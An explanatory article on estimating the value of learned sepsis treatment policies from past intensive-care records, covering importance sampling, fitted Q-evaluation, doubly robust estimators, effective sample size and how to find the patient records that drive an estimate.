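# Showing clinicians which patient records drive the estimated value of a learned treatment policy

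## How the value of a treatment policy is estimated from past intensive-care records

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which a program learns a rule for making a series of decisions, aiming for the highest total reward. In medicine, the rule is a treatment policy, which takes in a patient's current condition and returns a treatment. The usual test case is sepsis, a severe infection that leads to life-threatening organ dysfunction. According to *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026), this is because doctors treat sepsis in many successive steps, the outcome matters a great deal, and researchers have large collections of past cases to learn from.

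The value of a treatment policy is the average total reward patients would obtain if doctors followed it. Trying out a learned policy on patients just to measure survival would be irresponsible, so researchers estimate its value from the records of patients whose doctors made their own treatment decisions. This is called off-policy evaluation. The policy being tested is the evaluation policy, and the behaviour policy gives the probabilities with which clinicians chose each treatment. Where the two policies differ, the records do not show how the patient would have fared under the evaluation policy. The methods below are ways to compensate for this missing information.

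### One patient in four-hour steps

An invented patient, a woman of 64, arrives in intensive care with pneumonia and falling blood pressure. Her first state is a summary of her vital signs, blood tests, age and other illnesses at that moment. Over the next four hours the doctors give her 600 mL of intravenous fluid and no vasopressor (a drug, such as norepinephrine, that raises blood pressure). That pair of doses is the treatment. At the end of the four hours her blood pressure is still low and she is passing less urine, which puts her in a second state. The doctors then cut the fluid to 150 mL and start a low dose of norepinephrine.

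The first state, the first treatment, the reward for that step and the second state make up one transition. The reward is zero for most steps because the patient's final outcome has not yet occurred. Eighteen steps cover 72 hours. The full sequence up to the patient's survival or death is her trajectory.

### The AI Clinician

The best-known attempt to learn a policy from such sequences is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues described in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (*Nature Medicine*, 2018). They developed it on 17,083 admissions from a Boston teaching hospital, in the public MIMIC-III database, and tested it on 79,073 admissions from 128 other units across the United States, in the eRI database.

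Komorowski and colleagues described each patient in each four-hour step with 48 variables. A clustering algorithm grouped these snapshots into 750 states, each containing patients in similar condition. They divided fluid volume into five levels (none and four increasing ranges) and did the same for vasopressor dose, giving 25 possible treatments. The invented patient's first treatment is the highest fluid level with no vasopressor. A trajectory earned +100 if the patient was alive at 90 days and −100 if the patient had died, and no other rewards were given. A discount factor of 0.99 per step makes later rewards count slightly less, so a survivor with eighteen recorded steps scores $100 \times 0.99^{17} \approx 84.3$.

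To learn the policy, the researchers counted, for each patient state and treatment, how often patients moved to each other state. They dropped transitions that occurred fewer than five times, so the program could choose only treatments that doctors gave fairly regularly. They converted the remaining counts to probabilities and used these to estimate the value of a random policy. They then switched each state to the treatment with the highest estimated value, and repeated both steps until the policy stopped changing. The resulting policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors had given. In the test hospitals, patients were on vasopressors 17% of the time, and the policy would have raised this to 30%.

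The paper's main claim was that the value of the AI Clinician's treatments is "on average reliably higher than human clinicians". In the test hospitals, the median estimate was 84.5 for the AI policy and 56.9 for the clinicians. The paper also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the suggested ones. The outcome in these hospitals was death in hospital, because the test database lacked 90-day survival. Imperial College London titled its press account *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*. The researchers were more cautious when responding to critics. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) called the system a proof of concept, evaluated only on past data and far from ready to direct drug doses.

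So the claim rests on 84.5 against 56.9, and no patient ever received care under the policy that scored 84.5.

### Importance sampling: reweighting real patients

One family of methods keeps the real patients and their real outcomes but changes how much each patient counts. If the doctors happened to treat someone much as the evaluation policy would have, that person's outcome is good evidence about the policy and counts for more. At each step $t$, take the probability of the treatment the patient actually got under the evaluation policy $\pi_e$ and divide it by its probability under the behaviour policy $\pi_b$. Then multiply across all the steps:

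$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}, \qquad \rho_{1:H} = \rho_1 \times \rho_2 \times \cdots \times \rho_H$$

Here $s_t$ is the state, $a_t$ the treatment and $H$ the number of steps. The product $\rho_{1:H}$ is the patient's importance weight. Write $G = \sum_t \gamma^{t-1} r_t$ for the patient's return, which is the sum of rewards $r_t$ discounted by $\gamma$. Ordinary importance sampling then averages weight times return over all $N$ patients:

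$$\hat V_{\text{IS}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \rho^{i}_{1:H}\, G^{i}$$

When $\pi_b$ is known and the policy chooses only treatments that doctors sometimes gave, this estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many hypothetical datasets. It can still be far off on any single dataset. Suppose there are three patients with weights 20, 1 and 0.1, and only the first survived. Ignoring discounting, the estimate is $(2000 - 100 - 10)/3 = 630$, although the highest possible value is 100.

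Weighted importance sampling (WIS), which the AI Clinician study used, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients:

$$\hat V_{\text{WIS}} = \frac{\sum_{i} \rho^{i}_{1:H}\, G^{i}}{\sum_{i} \rho^{i}_{1:H}}$$

The same three patients now give $1890/21.1 \approx 89.6$, which is at least a possible value, though it still comes almost entirely from one survivor. WIS is biased, but the bias shrinks as the number of patients grows, and Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, found that it usually outperforms the unbiased version in practice.

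A third variant, per-decision importance sampling, goes back to Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000), in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*. It weights each reward only by the treatments that came before it:

$$\hat V_{\text{PDIS}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{t-1} \rho^{i}_{1:t}\, r^{i}_t$$

Per-decision importance sampling weights each reward only by the probability ratios up to that step, so a disagreement between the policy and the clinician on day three doesn't change the weight of a reward from day one. For the AI Clinician, this gives the same estimate as ordinary importance sampling, because the only reward comes at the last step and is weighted by the full product of ratios in both methods.

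If a policy names exactly one treatment per state, the ratio is zero the first time the doctors do something else, and the patient's whole record drops out of the estimate. Komorowski and colleagues avoided this by softening the policy, so that it takes its preferred treatment 99% of the time and spreads the remaining 1% over the others. Suppose the doctors chose the preferred treatment in a fifth of similar cases. Each step where they gave that treatment multiplies the patient's weight by $0.99/0.2 = 4.95$, while a step where they gave a different but equally common one multiplies it by about 0.002, if the 1% is split evenly among the other 24 treatments. The patient stays in the sum, but her outcome then has very little effect on the estimate.

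*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) describes importance sampling as a kind of sub-sampling that picks out the trajectories matching the proposed policy. The paper tested four modern variants on sepsis data and judged all of them unreliable for the task.

### Model-based estimates and fitted Q-evaluation

The other family predicts what would have happened. The most literal version builds a simulated patient from the transition counts and runs the policy on it. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, set out the calculation, which works backwards from the end of the stay. With $h$ steps remaining,

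$$Q^{h}(s,a) = \hat R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^{h-1}(s'), \qquad V^{h}(s) = \sum_a \pi_e(a \mid s)\, Q^{h}(s,a)$$

where $\hat R$ is the estimated average reward, $\hat P$ the estimated chance of moving to state $s'$, and $V^0 = 0$. $Q$ is the expected return of giving treatment $a$ now and following the policy afterwards. Averaging $V$ over the patients' first states gives the policy's value. A researcher can also draw random patient courses from $\hat P$, one step at a time, and average their outcomes; Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory Inspection*, call these simulated courses roll-outs.

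Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) skips the simulated patient and learns $Q$ by repeated regression. Start with $\hat Q_0 = 0$. In each round $k$, compute a target for every transition in the data, then fit a new function to the targets:

$$y = r + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi_e(a' \mid s')\, \hat Q_{k-1}(s', a'), \qquad \hat Q_k = \arg\min_{Q} \sum_{\text{transitions}} \big(Q(s,a) - y\big)^2$$

In the first round, FQE learns only which last steps ended in survival or death. Each later round carries that information back one more step, until it reaches admission. At the invented patient's second state, $a'$ is the treatment the evaluation policy would have given, not the norepinephrine her doctors started. FQE uses the predicted return for that treatment, which it learned from other patients who received it in a similar state. Her later course still counts as evidence about the treatments she received, but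 her own survival or death no longer determines the prediction for her first step. The estimate combines parts of many patients' stays.

FQE and the simulated-patient calculation give the same answer in a setting like the AI Clinician's, with a finite list of states and plain averages in each cell. Their answers differ when the state is a set of continuous measurements and the regression has to generalise from near neighbours.

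These methods give less variable estimates than importance sampling because they don't multiply a long series of ratios, but a wrong model biases the estimates. Jiang and Li point out that this bias is generally hard to measure from the data. Voloshin and colleagues tested 33 methods on eight simulated environments and found that no method was best in all of them. FQE did best among the direct methods when data were scarce. Long sequences hurt every method, especially the weight-based ones. None of the environments was medical, so the ranking may not hold for sepsis.

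A doubly robust estimator combines the two families. It starts from the model's prediction and uses the importance ratios only to correct the model's mistakes on real patients. Jiang and Li write it step by step, again from the end of the stay backwards:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}^{H+1-t} = \hat V(s_t) + \rho_t\big(r_t + \gamma \hat V_{\text{DR}}^{H-t} - \hat Q(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

If the model predicts well, the bracketed term is small, so a large ratio has less effect on the estimate. The estimator is called doubly robust because, with enough data, it gives the correct value if either the ratios or the model is right. This guarantee doesn't hold if both are wrong. If the model is poor, large weights again affect the estimate through the correction.

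### How sepsis papers use these numbers

Studies use different estimators, which makes their claims hard to compare. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, list sepsis papers that use WIS, several versions of doubly robust estimation and direct prediction. They then ran more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on a public sepsis dataset. How the learned policies ranked depended on the estimator and on how the researchers defined states and rewards, and in some set-ups a random policy scored better than the learned ones.

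Practice has changed little since. Researchers are still examining basic design decisions, and *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) examines the length of the time step. In Zhao's survey, acute-care studies still commonly learn from one or two intensive-care databases and then compare estimated returns, predicted outcomes or agreement with doctors' choices. Zhao accepts these estimates as a way to discard policies that the data can't support, but objects when a paper describes a high estimated return as clinical improvement. Zhao asks authors to report several estimators, uncertainty intervals and simple clinical baselines, and warns that agreement between estimators is only a diagnostic, because the estimators still depend on the assumptions they share.

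*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) applied that diagnostic in a stroke study. It compared the doubly robust and FQE estimates of a policy's improvement and set 0.02 as the largest acceptable gap. The gap was 0.055 with a standard reward and fell to 0.007 after the researchers adjusted the reward to remove confounding.

### The assumptions, and which ones the data can check

The first assumption is overlap, which means that every treatment the evaluation policy would choose was sometimes given to similar patients. Researchers can check this assumption by counting how often doctors gave those treatments. In their 2019 reply, Komorowski and colleagues reported that more than 5% of the doctors' choices matched the AI Clinician's preferred treatment in 513 of the 750 states, which leaves 237 states where 5% or less did. Even with good overlap at each step, few patients may match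 the policy for their whole stay. If doctors agreed with the policy half the time at every step, independently, about one patient in 262,000 would match it through all eighteen steps, and the test set had 79,073 patients.

The second assumption is that there is no unmeasured confounding, meaning that no factor missing from the records affected both the treatment and the outcome. Ji and colleagues give a simple example in which some patients are sick and others healthy. Doctors treat the sick patients aggressively, but more of them still die. If the state leaves out how ill patients were, treatment looks harmful, and a policy of never treating anyone can score well. No calculation on the same records can rule this out, because the information that would reveal the problem was not recorded. Adding more patients or using a better estimator doesn't help.

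Importance sampling also needs a correct behaviour policy, meaning the probabilities with which doctors chose each treatment. Researchers have to estimate these probabilities, and *More Robust Doubly Robust Off-policy Evaluation* (2018) notes that the method may then be biased. They can test the estimates on held-out patients and check how the results change when the estimates vary. Komorowski and colleagues kept the AI policy fixed and re-estimated the behaviour policy from 500 different clusterings of the training data. In 66.4% of the runs, the lower end of the interval for the AI policy's value was above the upper end of the clinicians' interval. In the other third, the intervals were not clearly separated, although the patients and the AI policy were the same.

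Model-based methods need a correct outcome model instead, and past records can only partly check whether the model is correct. In the 2019 reply, when the AI Clinician's simulated patients were treated as doctors had treated real ones, 22.47% died, compared with 22.5% in reality, and their stays averaged 14.51 steps, compared with 14.42. This match is reassuring, but it tests the model on the treatments doctors usually chose. The claimed improvement depends on the model's predictions where the learned policy departs from those treatments, which is where there are the fewest records.

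### What a confidence interval leaves out

Komorowski and colleagues used the bootstrap to calculate intervals for the AI Clinician's estimates. They drew a new set of patients at random from the original set, allowing repeats, recomputed the estimate, and did this 2,000 times. The spread of the results shows how much the estimate would change with a different draw from the same kind of records. It doesn't account for a flaw that all the records share, such as a missing severity measure, because every redraw has the same flaw. Komorowski and colleagues also acknowledge that, because WIS is biased, the interval may be biased too.

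WIS can also make the interval too narrow, because its estimate is always a weighted average of returns that patients actually had. If a few heavily weighted patients all survived, every resample that contains one of them gives an estimate near the top of the scale. The published numbers look rather like this. The middle half of the resampled estimates for the AI policy ran from 84.3 to 87.7. A survivor with eighteen recorded steps scores 84.3 and one with fourteen scores 87.75, so the range would make sense if one or two long-staying survivors held nearly all the weight in many resamples. A broader mix of long and short stays could produce the same range by chance, but that is hard to believe clinically. A group with stays of about fourteen steps scores 84.5 only if fewer than one in fifty die, and 16.4% of the real test patients died in hospital. Only the patients' weights would settle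 the question.

Stricter intervals have the opposite problem of being too wide. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the average of $n$ independent scores spanning a range $b$ lies within $b\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ of the truth with probability at least $1-\delta$. For ordinary importance sampling with rewards of ±100 and weights up to 100, the range is 20,000. With 17,083 patients and 95% confidence, the margin is about 208 either way, even though the policy's true value must lie between −100 and 100. Jiang and Li remark that strict intervals are usually too pessimistic, so people use approximations instead.

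In *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020) similarly argue that error bounds in general are either too conservative to be useful in most real applications or rest on assumptions that usually fail. Even a perfect interval wouldn't tell a clinician which patients' charts to examine. She can judge whether a blood pressure of 30 came from a slipped sensor, or whether a patient who recovered on a very large vasopressor dose was typical. But to find the records worth checking, she needs to know how much each patient counted toward the estimate, or how far the estimate would move if one record were removed.

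## How much each patient counts in an importance-sampling estimate

The importance weights alone give a rough idea of how much each patient counted toward an estimate. Recomputing the estimate without a patient gives a better idea, because the change reflects the patient's outcome as well as the weight.

### How a few patients end up with most of the weight

Suppose the evaluation policy has one recommended treatment per step, and clinicians choose that treatment with probability 0.4 at each of ten steps, independently. The chance that a patient's treatment matches the policy at all ten steps is $0.4^{10} \approx 0.000105$, or about one in 10,000. A patient who matches has an importance weight of $1/0.4^{10} \approx 9{,}500$, and every other patient has a weight of zero. Among 10,000 patient records, about one would be expected to have a nonzero weight.

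Softening the policy, as Komorowski and colleagues did, can still leave most of the weight on patients whose treatment matches the policy's preferred choice at every step. If the policy takes its preferred treatment 99% of the time and clinicians choose that treatment 40% of the time, each match multiplies a patient's weight by $0.99/0.4 = 2.475$. Each disagreement multiplies it by $0.01/0.6 \approx 0.017$, assuming that the policy and the clinicians divide their remaining probability among the other treatments in the same proportions. A patient who matches at all ten steps has a weight of about 8,600, compared with 58 for a patient with one disagreement and 0.4 for a patient with two. In a very large dataset, patients who match at every step would account for about 90% of the total weight.

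Most test sets are not that large. Among 500 patients there would probably be no full match, perhaps one patient with a single disagreement, and about five with two. WIS would give the patient with one disagreement about 96% of the weight, so the estimate would be close to that person's outcome, even though the doctors departed from the policy once. Because WIS divides by the sum of the weights, a reader couldn't tell from the estimate that no patient's treatment had fully matched the policy.

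### Effective sample size

The usual summary of how concentrated the weights are is the effective sample size. Writing $w_i$ for patient $i$'s importance weight $\rho^i_{1:H}$, it is

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

*A Causal Framework for Evaluating ICU Discharge Strategies* (2026) describes the effective sample size as the number of equally weighted patients whose plain average would vary as much as the weighted average does. It equals $N$ if all $N$ patients have equal weights, and 1 if one patient has all the weight.

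To derive the formula from that description, let $\bar w_i = w_i / \sum_k w_k$ be patient $i$'s share of the total weight, and assume that the shares are fixed and every return has the same variance $\sigma^2$. The weighted average then has variance $\sigma^2 \sum_i \bar w_i^2$, while a plain average of $n$ patients has variance $\sigma^2/n$. The two are equal when $n = 1/\sum_i \bar w_i^2$, which is the formula above.

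A researcher can also use the formula to predict, before running an evaluation, whether the effective sample size will be too small. Weights computed from the true behaviour policy average 1, so the effective sample size is roughly $N$ divided by the average squared weight. In the ten-step example, the AI Clinician's 79,073 test patients would give an effective sample size of about eight under the strict policy and ten under the softened one. For policies closer to practice, the effective sample size shrinks more slowly as steps are added. If doctors split evenly between two treatments at every step and the policy prefers one of them 75 to 25, the average squared ratio per step is $0.5 \times 1.5^2 + 0.5 \times 0.5^2 = 1.25$. Over eighteen steps, the average squared weight grows to $1.25^{18} \approx 55$, so 500 patients give an effective sample size of about nine.

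### What published studies report

*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested several sepsis policies on 500 held-out MIMIC-III patients. In its main policy, a language model proposes eight combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses, and a separately trained value model picks one. The estimate for this policy had an effective sample size of 1.9. The weights were scaled to average 1, so they summed to 500, and one patient had a weight of 333.4, two thirds of the total. Only three patients had weights above 10, and the effective sample size implies that these three accounted for more than nine tenths of the total. A neural-network policy in the style of the AI Clinician did even worse, with one patient accounting for 499.9 of the 500.

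Even when Pei and colleagues trained a small network only to copy clinicians' choices, its effective sample size was 2.46 out of a possible 500. They attribute this to small differences from the estimated behaviour policy that compound over the stay. They had also sharpened the network's probabilities so that it favoured common treatments more strongly than clinicians did, which probably made the differences larger. The estimated behaviour policy itself reached 500, but only because every ratio is 1 when a model is compared with itself. Pei and colleagues also cite a study of sedative dosing with an effective sample size of 3.33 out of 2,531 admissions, so such a low figure is not unique to their work.

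The stroke study, *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, had far more patients and a larger effective sample size, 93.6 out of 44,894. That is 0.21%, which the paper compares with a commonly recommended minimum of 10%. The percentage measures how far the policy departs from practice. The precision of a WIS estimate, by the derivation above, depends on the count, so 93.6 effective patients give the same precision whether the registry holds a hundred people or a million.

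The largest weight in the stroke study, $9.8 \times 10^{14}$, is more worrying than either figure. If the behaviour probabilities were right, the weights would average about 1, and the total for all 44,894 patients would be about 45,000. A single weight this large almost certainly means that the model assigned far too small a probability to treatments that some patients received. Effective sample size can't detect this error when it inflates many weights together, because multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change the result. Researchers should therefore report the average weight too, since a value far above 1 is evidence against the behaviour model.

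The number of decisions per stay also affects how much each patient counts. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* divided the same 18,377 stays into steps of one, two, four and eight hours and kept 15%, about 2,760, for testing. It softened each policy by mixing in 10% of the behaviour policy, and it capped very large weights. It scored survival as 100 and death as 0, and the clinicians' average was 94.09. The table gives the results for policies trained and tested at the same step length, using a nearest-neighbour model of the clinicians' choices.

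| Step length | Effective sample size | WIS estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 47.7 | 95.82 |
| 2 hours | 81.5 | 95.16 |
| 4 hours | 161.8 | 94.92 |
| 8 hours | 305.9 | 94.06 |

Shorter steps give the policy more chances to disagree with the doctors, so fewer patients keep a meaningful weight. The estimated value also drops towards the clinicians' average as the effective sample size grows. Four rows with overlapping intervals are weak evidence, but the same pattern appeared across all the candidate policies on the validation data, where WIS was close to 100 at small effective sample sizes and lower at larger ones.

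About 94% of the patients in this dataset survived. If two patients hold nearly all the weight, the chance that both survived is about 88% under any policy, and when both did, weighted importance sampling (WIS) gives an estimate near 100. One of the neural-network policies had an effective sample size of 2.19 and a WIS estimate of 96.88, with an interval from 91.58 to 99.89. A researcher who tries hundreds of candidate policies and keeps the one with the highest WIS estimate will tend to pick one whose weight happens to fall mostly on a few survivors.

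The researchers guarded against this by requiring a minimum effective sample size, set by hand at 40, 60, 145 and 275 for the four step lengths. They acknowledge that no standard exists for such cutoffs and that setting them by hand may have skewed the results. The selected policies also didn't always meet the cutoffs on new patients. Of the 16 selected policies trained with a neural-network model of the doctors' choices, 9 fell below the relevant cutoff on the test set. The choice of behaviour model also affects the weights directly, and the researchers left out evaluations that used the neural-network model because they gave low effective sample sizes.

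Another way to raise the effective sample size is to change the policy being evaluated. For a second hospital, in Beijing, Pei and colleagues blended every tested policy with the estimated behaviour policy. They gave the tested policy the largest share that, at every time step, kept the effective sample size of the validation patients at 10 or more and each patient's share of the weight at 10% or less. In the comparisons built on the imitation network, the effective sample size then never fell below 97. On the American data, choosing among eight proposals had raised the imitation network's doubly robust estimate by 1.361 on a scale from −1 to 1, with an interval that just included zero. In Beijing the gain was 0.010. This smaller gain can't be attributed to blending alone, because the hospital, the patients and the list of treatments had also changed. But blending does shrink any difference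 between policies, and the well-supported estimate describes a policy closer to what doctors already do.

### What effective sample size leaves out

Dutta, Liu and Tang (2026), in *Clarifying Uncertainty Quantification in Off-Policy Evaluation*, argue that researchers read too much into the effective sample size. It depends only on the weights, because the outcome variance $\sigma^2$ cancels out in the derivation above. Suppose the weights give an effective sample size of 10, and survivors score +100 and non-survivors −100. With the same weights, the standard error of the estimate is about 9 points if 2% of similar patients die and about 32 points if half die.

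Dutta and colleagues also object to comparing different kinds of estimator by their effective sample sizes. FQE doesn't use trajectory weights, so the concentration of those weights doesn't directly affect its precision. In Pei and colleagues' tests, a policy that always chose the treatment the value model rated highest had an effective sample size of 1.09 and an FQE estimate of 0.684. The low effective sample size shows that the policy rarely agrees with the doctors, which is a reason to worry about how far FQE had to extrapolate, but it doesn't measure FQE's error.

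Dutta and colleagues propose comparing estimators by the width of their confidence intervals instead, and using simulations to check how often those intervals contain the true value. Width provides information that the weights don't. For the imitation network, the doubly robust interval ran from −0.819 to 0.896, which covers most of the possible range and is a good reason not to use the estimate of −0.481. But the FQE interval for the same policy ran from 0.570 to 0.597, so a reader who went by width would trust FQE. However, Pei and colleagues computed that interval without refitting the FQE models, so it leaves out the uncertainty in the models.

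Simulation can expose such intervals because the true value is known. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026), a benchmark of allocation problems outside medicine, scored 12,960 nominal 95% intervals against exact values. Intervals from ordinary importance sampling contained the true value close to 95% of the time where the weights were safe, but only 89% of the time in one of the harder settings. Coverage dropped in the same settings that the benchmark's test for fragile weights had flagged. Intervals from weighted importance sampling (WIS) contained the true value more than 95% of the time because they were wide. The benchmark doesn't show how intervals behave over eighteen steps of sepsis care, but it suggests that weight diagnostics keep some value as a warning about the intervals. A tiny effective sample size is a good reason to reject a WIS estimate,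 though passing that check isn't enough to accept one.

### Removing one patient

Effective sample size is a single number for the whole dataset. To find the particular patients behind an estimate, Gottesman and colleagues compute the influence of each one. The influence of patient $j$ is the estimate without that patient minus the full estimate:

$$I_j = \hat V_{-j} - \hat V$$

A negative influence means that the estimate falls when the patient leaves the data, so the patient was holding it up. For importance sampling the unit is usually a whole trajectory, because the weight belongs to the whole stay. (For FQE, Gottesman and colleagues remove single transitions instead.)

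Ordinary importance sampling is a plain average of the products $w_i G_i$. Removing patient $j$ takes $w_j G_j$ out of the sum $N \hat V_{\text{IS}}$ and leaves $N-1$ patients:

$$I_j = \frac{N\hat V_{\text{IS}} - w_j G_j}{N-1} - \hat V_{\text{IS}} = \frac{\hat V_{\text{IS}} - w_j G_j}{N-1}$$

In WIS the denominator is the total weight $W = \sum_i w_i$, and the patient's own weight leaves it too:

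$$I_j = \frac{W\hat V_{\text{WIS}} - w_j G_j}{W - w_j} - \hat V_{\text{WIS}} = \frac{w_j}{W - w_j}\left(\hat V_{\text{WIS}} - G_j\right)$$

The fraction is the patient's weight relative to everyone else's. The bracket is the distance between the estimate and the patient's own return. A patient strongly influences the WIS estimate only if they have a large share of the weight and a return far from the estimate.

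Per-decision importance sampling and the doubly robust estimator are also plain averages over patients, so their influence has the same form as in ordinary importance sampling. Only the patient's contribution changes:

$$I_j^{\text{PDIS}} = \frac{1}{N-1}\left(\hat V_{\text{PDIS}} - \sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{t-1}\rho^{j}_{1:t}\, r^{j}_t\right), \qquad I_j^{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{N-1}\left(\hat V_{\text{DR}} - D_j\right)$$

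$$D_j = \sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{t-1}\Big(\rho^{j}_{1:t}\big(r^j_t - \hat Q(s^j_t,a^j_t)\big) + \rho^{j}_{1:t-1}\hat V(s^j_t)\Big), \qquad \rho^j_{1:0} = 1$$

The outcome model in a doubly robust estimate can reduce the effect of a heavy weight. In a one-step case, a survivor with a weight of 20 and a return of 100 contributes $20 \times 100 = 2{,}000$ under ordinary importance sampling. If the outcome model had predicted a return of 90, the same patient's doubly robust contribution would be $20 \times (100 - 90) + 90 = 290$.

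Pei and colleagues used a weighted doubly robust estimator, which divides by the sum of the weights separately at every step. Its influence therefore has a WIS-like fraction at every step:

$$I_j^{\text{WDR}} = \sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{t-1}\left[\frac{\rho^j_{1:t}}{W_t - \rho^j_{1:t}}\Big(M_t - \big(r^j_t - \hat Q(s^j_t,a^j_t)\big)\Big) + \frac{\rho^j_{1:t-1}}{W_{t-1} - \rho^j_{1:t-1}}\Big(C_t - \hat V(s^j_t)\Big)\right]$$

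Here $W_t$ is the total weight at step $t$, $M_t$ is the weighted average of the model's errors $r_t - \hat Q(s_t,a_t)$, and $C_t$ is the weighted average of $\hat V(s_t)$. All these formulas take little computation because, once a program has stored the estimate and the weight totals, it can find each patient's influence without going through the other patients again.

### A worked example

Five invented patients have weights 8, 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Patients 1 and 3 survived, and the others died. Ignoring discounting, WIS gives

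$$\frac{800 - 100 + 50 - 50 - 0}{10} = 70$$

These patients' average return under their doctors was −20, so the policy appears to improve on the doctors by 90 points. The effective sample size is $100/65.5 \approx 1.5$.

| Patient | Weight | Return | Influence on WIS | Influence on ordinary importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | +100 | −120 | −165 |
| 2 | 1 | −100 | +18.9 | +60 |
| 3 | 0.5 | +100 | −1.6 | +22.5 |
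| 4 | 0.5 | −100 | +8.9 | +47.5 |
| 5 | 0 | −100 | 0 | +35 |

Removing patient 1 from the data lowers the WIS estimate from 70 to −50. The doctors' average also drops to −50, so the whole apparent improvement of 90 points came from that one record, which a clinician should read first.

The last column is harder to use. Ordinary importance sampling gives an estimate of 140 here, which is higher than any patient can score. Patient 5 has a weight of zero, but removing this patient raises the estimate by 35 because the same total is divided among four people instead of five. Patient 3 survived, but removing patient 3 also raises the estimate, because a contribution of 50 is below the average of 140. Both increases come from the arithmetic, so a clinician would not find the reason for them in these patients' charts.

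### Patients who mask each other

If the weights are instead 4, 4, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and patients 1, 2 and 4 survive, WIS again gives 70, and the effective sample size doubles to 3.0. Removing either patient 1 or patient 2 lowers the estimate by only 20 points, to 50, but removing both lowers it by 120 points, to −50.

Removing patient 1 looks even more harmless when measured by the policy's claimed improvement over the doctors. The doctors' average in this dataset is 20, so the policy's apparent advantage is 50 points. Without patient 1, WIS is 50 and the doctors' average is 0, so the advantage is still exactly 50. Without either of the two heavily weighted survivors, the policy is about 17 points worse than the doctors. Each survivor masks the other's influence, because when one is removed, the other takes over most of the weight and has the same outcome.

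Masking gets worse when the weight is spread over more patients. If eight survivors with a weight of 1 each replace the two heavy survivors, the estimate is still 70. Removing any one of the eight lowers it by 3.3 points, or 4.8%, while removing all eight lowers it by 120 points, as before. Gottesman and colleagues used a threshold of 5% in their experiments, which would exclude all eight of these patients from the clinician's review. The clinician would see only the two patients who died, whose influences are 27% and 13%, and both of their outcomes count against the policy.

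This lopsidedness affects any WIS estimate near the top of its scale, such as the AI Clinician's median of 84.5. A survivor with eighteen steps has a return of 84.3. Even if that patient had half the total weight, removing their record would change an estimate of 84.5 by only 0.2 points. If a patient died after the same number of steps, removing their record would change the estimate by more than a 5% threshold once they had about 2.4% of the weight.

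Checking every group of patients isn't practical, since 500 patients form 124,750 pairs and more than 20 million groups of three. For WIS, there is a faster way to test whether the policy still beats a fixed value $c$, such as the doctors' average. The estimate for the remaining patients stays above $c$ exactly when the sum of their $w_i(G_i - c)$ is positive. A program can therefore sort the patients by $w_i(G_i - c)$ from largest to smallest and delete them in that order until the sum is no longer positive. The number deleted is the smallest number of patients whose removal erases the policy's advantage over $c$. It is one in the original five-patient example, with $c = -20$, and two in the masked version, with $c = 20$. This count is easy to explain to clinicians, who can then review the deleted patients' charts together.

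### What the formulas hold fixed

Gottesman and colleagues call their influence calculations exact, but they are exact only if removing a patient leaves every other patient's weight unchanged. In practice, researchers estimate the behaviour policy from records, often the same ones used to evaluate the learned policy, so removing a patient can change other patients' weights. Suppose 50 patients were in a similar condition at some step, and two of them received the treatment that the learned policy prefers. The estimated probability of that treatment is 0.04, and the ratio for each of the two is 25. If one of them is removed, the estimated probability falls to 1/49 and the other's ratio rises to 49. The formulas ignore this change, so they can show a modest influence for a patient whose record is all that keeps a similar patient's weight down.

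How much this matters depends on the behaviour model. In the time-step study, the researchers fitted a separate nearest-neighbour model to each part of the data, including the test patients, so removing a test patient would change other patients' weights. Because the model averaged over several hundred neighbouring steps, removing one patient would hardly change the estimated probability of a common treatment, but it could noticeably change the probability of a treatment that only a handful of those neighbours received. Fitting the probabilities to the same patients makes the influence formula an approximation, but it isn't a mistake, and it can even make the value estimate more accurate than using the true probabilities.

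The doubly robust formula has a similar gap. Gottesman and colleagues assume that the outcome model comes from independent data. Pei and colleagues met this assumption by fitting their FQE models on 4,043 training patients and evaluating on 500 others. Removing one of the 500 therefore leaves the outcome model unchanged. But the 4,043 training patients affect every predicted value, and the formula assigns them no influence. A mistaken blood pressure in a training record could distort the estimate, and nobody reviewing the test patients would find it.

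Refitting everything after removing each patient in turn is exact but takes a lot of computation. A faster option is to use the formulas to shortlist patients and refit the models only for them. This would correct the influence calculated for each shortlisted patient, but it would still miss any patient whose removal changes the estimate mainly by changing the fitted models.

### Dividing by the estimate

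To make an influence easier to interpret, Gottesman and colleagues divide its size by the size of the estimate:

$$\tilde I_j = \frac{|I_j|}{|\hat V|}$$

They flag a case for review when this exceeds 0.05. They don't derive that threshold from anything, and a different one would give the clinician a longer or shorter list.

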